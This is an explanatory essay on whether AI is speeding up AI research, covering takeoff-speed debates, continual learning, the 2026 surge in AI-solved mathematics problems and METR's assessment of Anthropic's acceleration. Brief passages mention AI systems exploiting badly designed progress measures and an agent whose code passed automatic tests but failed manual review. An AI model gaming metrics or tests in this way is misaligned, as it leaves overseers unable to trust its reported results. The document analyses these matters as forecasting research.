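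Finally, a jump may exist only in the measurements. A test that gives no credit for a 20-digit answer with one wrong digit can show a sudden improvement even if the earlier answers were nearly as useful. Measuring at too few points can have the same effect. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a method that makes small models 1.1 times as efficient but large ones four times as efficient. The gain would look sudden to anyone who tested only those two sizes. A jump is an artefact if it disappears when researchers score the same work differently or measure it more often.

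### Learning from much less text

AI researchers often suggest that a new method might bring a real jump by letting AI systems learn from far less data or learn on the job.

Someone who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 150 million by age 20, or roughly 200 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 75,000 times as many.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a child also sees things, handles them and asks questions, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning. A model also learns facts from far more languages and fields than any person knows. The whole gap may be impossible to close, but closing even a small part of it would be very useful.

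The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the number of training tokens. If a new method cut the number of tokens by a factor of ten with no other drawback, a company could train the same model in 9 days instead of 90, or train ten such models in 90 days. It could also train a model ten times as large, but each copy would cost about ten times as much to run, so the company could run fewer AI researchers. With a tenth of the tokens, the model would still be trained on 7,500 times as much language as a person hears.

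Software improvements currently take about 15 months to make training ten times as efficient, so a company that found a method with the same effect overnight would gain about 15 months of progress. A method that needed less data but more computation per token might not free any chips, though it would still help in fields where data is scarce.

Past gains in pre-training seem to have come mostly in smaller steps. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes Patel's study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and public datasets improved mostly through better filtering and better synthetic data, which is text that AI systems write for training. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues also think that algorithms have become more efficient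 largely through many small changes (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two big changes account for most of the gain. But even a major invention like the Transformer could have produced a fairly smooth trend, because its advantage grew as companies trained larger models.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep gaining lasting skills from its work after training. A new employee who spends a week discovering that a benchmark is unreliable will remember it next month, and may be quicker to suspect other benchmarks. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. An agent can learn from the text it is working with, but it loses the lesson when that text is removed, unless it has saved a note.

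Notes are a partial substitute for storing lessons in a model's weights. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that an agent has to find and use the right file each time, which takes effort it could have spent on the task. Once a lesson is in the weights, the model doesn't have to look it up, and the lesson may also help with related problems. But changing the weights can damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

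In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reduced how much a model forgets when it learns new facts. When they taught a model new facts by ordinary further training, its score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. When they instead changed only the small part of the network that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text, it learned the facts just as well and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

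Remembering facts is probably easier than acquiring an experienced researcher's judgement. In September 2026 Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still considered continual learning unsolved. Millidge told Patel that if there were no superintelligence by 2036, a likely technical reason would be that models had failed both to learn continually and to generalise beyond their training tasks.

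Copies of a model that learned continually could also pool what they learned, as in the firm of copies that Patel imagines. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day, together they would gain as much experience as one person does in 40 years of work, though much of it would be repetitive.

A slow form of pooling already exists. People and coding agents write code, people choose what to keep, and companies train later models on some of it. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, reported 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Sunehag.

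A faster way would be for each copy to update its own weights and for the company to merge the updates, for example by averaging them. Averaging works only if the updates are compatible. If one copy learns to repeat its experiments more often and another learns to repeat them less, the two updates may cancel out. But if merging worked reliably, lessons could spread in hours rather than arriving months later in the next model, which would greatly shorten what Ord calls the generation time.

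### Whether cruder versions come first

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like the brain, expects a far larger jump than either ability would bring to today's models (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He thinks large language models are the wrong kind of AI to become superintelligent.

Byrnes thinks the human brain proves that a better learning method exists. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the same design was enough for humans to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that AI researchers haven't found.

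Byrnes guesses that once a system with that core does anything impressive, it might take 0 to 30 person-years of research to make it superintelligent. That research could take two years or almost no time, and a single training run might be enough. Byrnes also thinks one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. The jump wouldn't depend on AI doing research, or on returns to research above 1, because so little research would remain.

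The argument relies on a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models quickly acquire human knowledge by imitating human text, but imitation doesn't take them far beyond that knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from the beginning. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person was hard, but getting it far beyond that level took little extra work.

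*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives an influential argument for continuous AI progress. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. An AI system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, so the more intelligent system would arrive in a world that had already changed.

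Paul Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. That means growth averaging about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth. Christiano also gave roughly a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo notes that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view.

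People who expect a jump also argue that a small change to an ape's brain made civilisation possible. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, so there was a lot of room for sudden improvement when the pressures changed. AI companies select for useful abilities all the time, so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps.

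Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if hundreds of person-years of research couldn't solve some problem that still let the system do impressive things, and Byrnes can't see what that problem would be. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave language models as a counterexample, because they took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain most of their core ideas. The commenter added that developers might combine a new method with language models, which would make the method's arrival more gradual. Byrnes thinks language models improved slowly because they depend much more heavily on data and compute than a brain-like system would.

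The smooth progress of language models supports Christiano, but it can't rule out a jump from a method that works differently. Byrnes's view is hard to test in advance because the new method would look unimpressive until shortly before the jump. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier. Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases are among the exceptions.

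Part of Byrnes's case has become less convincing. In 2025, Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine, and used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how long a solution can go unfound despite a large prize. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis in November 2026 by working with the company's Claude models. If language models can help with that, they might also find a better learning method. Byrnes had considered this possibility, but thought the jump would be much the same whether humans or language models made the discovery.

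### When more researchers refine the same recipe

Even if much better methods exist, a million AI researchers might not find them. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI company Baseten, told Patel that whether they would depends on how far the current approach, a Transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learning system that could run on a chip.

The recipe may be a local optimum, which small changes can't improve much even though a very different recipe would be far better. AI researchers could then make the recipe cheaper and more reliable, but each gain would be smaller than the last.

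This could easily happen, because companies have spent years tuning the current recipe. A new design will usually lose its first comparison with the current one, even if it would win after the same amount of tuning. An AI researcher that gets credit only for beating the best existing score would learn to abandon such designs early.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) similarly expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large groups of chips. Lambert expects this to make experiments far easier, but doesn't expect it to make the models themselves very different.

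A company could partly avoid the trap by judging unusual designs on how fast they improve, not on how good they are at first. If it had two million AI researchers, assigning 1% of them to such designs would provide 20,000 people's worth of labour, more than frontier companies employ in research today. Chips would be harder to spare, since 1% of OpenAI's research chips in October 2025 was only about 6,200 H100s.

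Sunehag describes progress as often S-shaped. A new method improves slowly at first, then rapidly as people learn to use it, and then yields smaller gains. If O'Neill's worry is right, the returns to research will fall as the current recipe nears its limit, no matter how many AI researchers a company adds. Finding a better method could start another rapid phase.

### Patel's case for persistent search

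In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that today's AI is already good at the kind of search that would find a new method. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automation would then fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that would be a roughly sixfold speed-up.

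Patel changed position mainly because AI systems have solved hard problems in mathematics through great persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Those abilities matter a lot in mathematics, where people value a proof largely for what it helps them understand. An AI company mainly wants a method that works, so Patel thinks working through thousands of ordinary ideas would be much more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

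Patel's main historical example comes from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Many researchers knew before the 2017 paper that attention, which lets a network draw on the most relevant parts of a text, could make training easier to run in parallel and carry information over longer distances in the text.

Two years looks like a slight overestimate. Researchers had used attention for translation since 2014, but the paper on residual connections came out in December 2015 and layer normalisation, another part of the Transformer, followed in 2016. Someone working in mid-2015 would have had to invent those parts or find substitutes. It is also much easier to see which parts belong together after somebody has combined them.

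Still, a brute-force search could test a surprisingly large number of combinations. Suppose a field has 100 known components, and testing each combination takes 40 hours on one H100. With 620,000 H100s, a company could test every set of three in about 10 hours, every set of four in about 11 days and every set of five in nearly seven months. Larger sets, or several ways of connecting the same components, would require judgement about which combinations to test. These searches would also have taken much longer on the far weaker chips of 2015.

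The example supports both Christiano and Patel. A useful combination may have gone unnoticed for a while, but cruder networks with attention came before it.

Patel has since replied to several objections, including one from a reader who uses AI every day at work and saw no sign of such rapid progress. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that its inability to learn on the job makes it less productive. But in Patel's view, AI could be good at AI research specifically, and better learning methods would then improve it at everything else. AI doing this research could discover continual learning without needing it to start.

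Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work, because AI systems can exploit a bad one. Patel suggests measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that methods tend to carry over from one use to another. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

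This reply is strong for pre-training, where better prediction has accompanied better models for years, but weaker for skills such as choosing a research direction, which take a long time to judge.

Wu also objected that someone has to produce the data. Patel replies that machine learning researchers, not experts in other fields, made the main improvements to the public datasets in the study. But that study covers only pre-training. Companies also buy practice tasks and ways of grading them from specialists. According to Sunehag, such tasks were part of nearly half of the new model-training projects at Scale AI, a data supplier, in February 2026. AI researchers would have to replace the specialists' expertise or keep waiting for it.

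### What happened in mathematics

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The recent rate was at least 70 times the earlier average.

The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 372 results after giving a model 4,000 open problems. OpenAI said 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The release also covered 90 entries on a list of the top 500 open problems.

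So many results appeared on one day partly because OpenAI published them together. But this can't explain djbinder's count, which covers six months and ranks problems by mathematicians' interest in them. Mathematicians also saw more than a change in the numbers. Tim Santens, who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction".

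Automating the search for proofs was enough to produce the wave of results, so the wave didn't come from automating the last human task either. People still chose the problems and had to check many of the answers. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

A new method is harder to rule out because companies keep many methods secret. But there were several warnings. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any school competition problems in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved some little-studied open problems early in 2026. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break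 down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

This looks most like steady gains in ability that produced an abrupt rise in results. Someone who tested models on increasingly hard problems could have predicted the rise, but tracking only famous open problems would have given little warning. However, five milestones are not a measured trend, and a new training method could have contributed at any stage.

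Problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were already being solved before the surge. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on a public list between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier without the list's curator knowing, so the count is an unreliable measure of new mathematics.

More computation can't fully explain the surge. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. Even if each of the 4,000 attempts used 20 million tokens, the total would be 80 billion, less than the Navier–Stokes proof took. With failed attempts included, each result would have cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000.

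The surge in solutions to famous problems can't last long at this rate. If another 32 were solved every six months, the remaining 68 would all be solved in about 13 months, though the hardest will probably take longer. Mathematicians can pose new problems, but the backlog that made the jump so large took decades to build up.

### How far AI research resembles mathematics

Among the 300 most-discussed mathematics problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. These counts don't support Patel's view that AI has been disproportionately good at the easily checked parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples.

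This strengthens Patel's broader argument, because general proofs often require connecting distant ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant part of mathematics. AI research also has many ideas that might be useful in unexpected places. But applying a known trick is different from inventing one, and none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined in their tests of AI research contained a new component.

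The biggest difference is that an experiment is a less reliable check than Lean and can need far more computing power. Suppose a company tests 4,000 ideas and 372 of them really help, which matches OpenAI's success rate in mathematics. If all the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones pass its small experiments, the company will be left with 553 ideas, 181 of them useless. Repeating those 553 experiments would leave only about nine useless ideas if the errors were random, but it wouldn't remove ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones.

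So the number of promising ideas in AI research could make a similar jump, especially in work that needs only small experiments, such as speeding up code. A company might go from a few good ideas a week to hundreds. AI progress would speed up much less if most of those ideas then had to wait for large experiments.

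## What has been measured inside AI companies

The most detailed public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

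METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team wasn't unanimous.

### How the capability index works

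METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks. In this kind of index, every model has an ability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores under a formula like this:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. It scores 73% if its ability is one unit higher, 88% if two units higher, 95% if three and 98% if four. A rise from 95% to 98% therefore reflects the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%.

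This lets researchers compare models that took different tests, but it makes the index unreliable once models get almost everything right. A few faulty questions can then shift a model's estimated ability by a whole unit. METR warned that models are increasingly close to the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks.

The formula also assumes that most of a benchmark's tasks are of medium difficulty, with fewer very easy or very hard ones. Under a different assumption, the same scores can give a different rate of progress.

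### Estimates of the acceleration

METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

At 1.9x, one year brings nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate. But Brinsa notes that the 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about task difficulty. Most alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out an acceleration of only 10%.

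METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x is too high an estimate of the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own figures more.

The assessment includes models that Anthropic never released. METR placed them on the timeline by the date when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. These newer models make a lasting change in the pace more plausible, whereas the public models alone could also fit a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change. However, METR relied on records of the internal models' scores and didn't try the models itself.

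AI may also be improving faster at well-specified tasks than at other research work. Companies can train models directly on problems with checkable answers, and these problems are also easy to put in a benchmark. In much research work, though, an experiment can give a clear result and still leave a researcher unsure what to try next. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), and did far better at some types of task than others.

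### How much of it comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.18 times the old rate without AI's contribution. Dividing the headline figure of 1.9 by 1.18 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.6x.

Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life".

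METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. Counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

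Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute doesn't change, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Doubling labour alone would make progress 46% faster.

This argument relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, and figures for its experiment compute over time would be a better test. AI might also have contributed indirectly to the extra chips, if the company bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. But the distinction between AI's direct effect and the effect of extra chips still matters for forecasts, because a company can't increase its supply of chips as quickly as it can start more AI agents.

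Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt a method that OpenAI already had. After METR's assessment came out, a pseudonymous writer on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so the industry as a whole isn't improving four times as fast as before.

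This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to judge whether it also explains the pace a year later, because most of the evidence that led METR to credit AI isn't public. If the explanation is right, Anthropic's pace should stay near its new level instead of continuing to rise.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

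The findings on bottlenecks have the same problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't check how METR weighed factors such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. The finding is some evidence against an imminent limit, but it is of little help in predicting what would happen with a thousand times as much research labour.

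METR also did not fully control what it could examine. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

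Redactions can make a company's public claims look more certain than its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the research speedup from AI at less than 2x, though still significant. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

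### More AI labour than progress

AI labour has grown far more than the pace of AI progress, which has roughly doubled. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Together with METR's estimate, these figures suggest that AI progress speeds up much less than proportionally as AI labour grows.

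But the 3.1 figure counts only how long agents run, not how many discoveries or successful experiments they produce (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). One agent running day and night completes three eight-hour workdays every 24 hours, so a single agent per researcher would almost be enough to reach that figure (Tunguz, 2026, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*).

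To estimate how strongly the pace responds to labour, we need to know what an agent's day is worth. If it is worth as much as a researcher's, human and AI labour together come to 4.1 times human labour alone. A pace of 1.9 then implies an exponent of ln 1.9 ÷ ln 4.1, or 0.45. The table shows other assumptions:

| Increase in effective research labour | Exponent if the pace is 1.9× | Exponent if the pace is 1.4× |
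|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (an agent's day is worth a tenth of a researcher's) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.5× (Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 4.1× (an agent's day is worth a researcher's) | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 12× (a poll of Anthropic's staff) | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The same data on AI use could make the response look very weak or impossibly strong. The calculation also combines OpenAI's labour with Anthropic's pace, and attributes all of the acceleration to labour. If extra experiment compute caused some of it, the true exponents are lower.

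The share of work that AI leads is just as hard to interpret. It grew more than 26-fold in six months, but mainly because it started near zero. The share led by people fell only from about 99% to 74%, which alone can explain only part of a doubled pace.

Delays push the exponents in the other direction. When an agent improves a training method in August, the gain may not appear in the index until Anthropic has trained its next model, months later. METR's estimate also covers a whole year, and much of the AI labour was done near the end of it, so some of the effect may not have shown up yet.

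### Why people misjudge their own productivity

Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI would avoid some of these problems, but people can be badly wrong about this, as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial were. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and found that those tasks took 19% longer.

Code quality may partly explain why people get a false impression. METR also gave an AI agent a small set of tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Someone who sees the tests pass may think the job is nearly done when much of the work remains.

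The trial is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR began another experiment in August 2025, but developers were reluctant to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined. Timing the work had become difficult too, because if a developer spends an hour supervising agents on four tasks, it isn't clear whether each task took an hour or 15 minutes.

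METR (2026) reviewed an internal survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

The 12x figure is even less reliable. It comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were exact, it would measure how fast people finish their tasks, not how much sooner Anthropic has a better model.

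### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the 12x figure might be close to the truth. She didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she works backwards from the doubled pace to the increase in research labour needed to produce it.

In Cotra's model, overall capability is the product of training compute and software quality. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so for overall progress to have doubled in speed, software progress must have more than doubled. Software now has to improve three times as fast if it used to contribute half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it contributed two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

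Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding software improvements. If the pace is proportional to the square root of labour, making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Progress has also been fast for several months, which has used up some of the easier ideas. Cotra allows for this and guesses that researchers now need to be about 10 times as productive to maintain the new pace.

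This means each researcher works at ten times normal speed, including when reading, thinking and talking. That would produce more than a team of ten working at normal speed.

The 10x estimate depends on every step before it, so its match with the staff poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing either of two assumptions gives figures far below 12. If Anthropic's experiment compute also rose to twice its previous trend, the same method gives a starting range of 2 to 4.5 times as much labour, instead of 4 to 9. If the true acceleration is 1.4x, software has to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour.

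Cotra argues that faster researchers will build better AI sooner, which will make them faster still. On a naive extrapolation, this leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows how much depends on how strongly the gains compound. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one, so that the next year's worth of former progress takes six months. The table shows how long the next five years' worth would take:

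| Rise in pace after each year's worth of former progress | Time for the next five years' worth |
|---|---|
| None | 30 months |
| 20% | 22 months |
| 41% | 17 months |
| 100% | 12 months |

METR's data aren't enough to determine which row is right, because they show only one change in the pace. The pace could also stop rising or fall back if ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves. Cotra accepts that research labour has to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace. The extrapolation is a good reason to take an early explosion seriously, but nobody has yet measured the compounding it depends on.

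The pace of progress has also surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This suggests that some models of AI research were too cautious, though it is again uncertain how much of the acceleration came from AI.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to something else such as faster growth in compute.

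METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. At the start of November, Anthropic said in its filing for a public share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought Anthropic already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

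So the announcement shows that a company with access to the redacted evidence expects a 2x speed-up, but it doesn't measure one. Anthropic did have reason to be careful about what it told investors. METR's estimate doesn't settle the question either, because its baseline differs from the policy's. METR compared the latest year with Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so the ratio could be lower by that measure.

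### What another two years of data could show

If companies keep publishing these figures, it should become easier to tell the possibilities apart. Suppose that effective research labour grows fourfold each year from now on, and that nothing else changes, including the difficulty of research. The pace relative to 2024–25 would then be:

| Response | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
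| Sublinear (exponent of 0.3) | 1.9× | 2.9× | 4.4× |
| Linear | 1.9× | 7.6× | 30× |
| Sublinear, with a fivefold jump in mid-2028 | 1.9× | 2.9× | 22× |

A linear response would be obvious within a year, even with measurements as rough as METR's, but a sublinear one would be much harder to detect. The present interval reaches 2.8x, so an estimate of 2.9x in late 2027 might not be clearly different from no further acceleration. The difference should be visible by late 2028 if there are benchmarks hard enough to measure it.

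With a sudden jump, the index would end up close to the linear result by late 2028, but it would rise slowly for a year and a half and then climb steeply within a few months. Annual averages would blur this pattern, so researchers would need scores for each internal model and the dates when staff began using it.

If the jump came from automating the last human tasks, it should arrive as the share of work led by AI approaches 100%. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is almost fully automated by the end of that year. A jump from a new training method could come at any time, even if the share of work led by AI had not changed much.

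Growth in experiment compute could still make the effect of AI labour look larger than it is. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold rise in both labour and experiment compute makes progress four times as fast. Someone who looked only at labour would see a proportional gain, although a fourfold rise in labour alone would have made progress only about twice as fast. To separate the two effects, companies would therefore have to publish their experiment compute alongside their AI labour and capability scores.

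OpenAI's November report grouped its measures into inputs (such as agent use), the research process, and outputs (including OpenAI's own version of the capability index). With a few more reports like this, researchers could compare changes in OpenAI's AI labour with later changes in its own models, rather than with Anthropic's progress.
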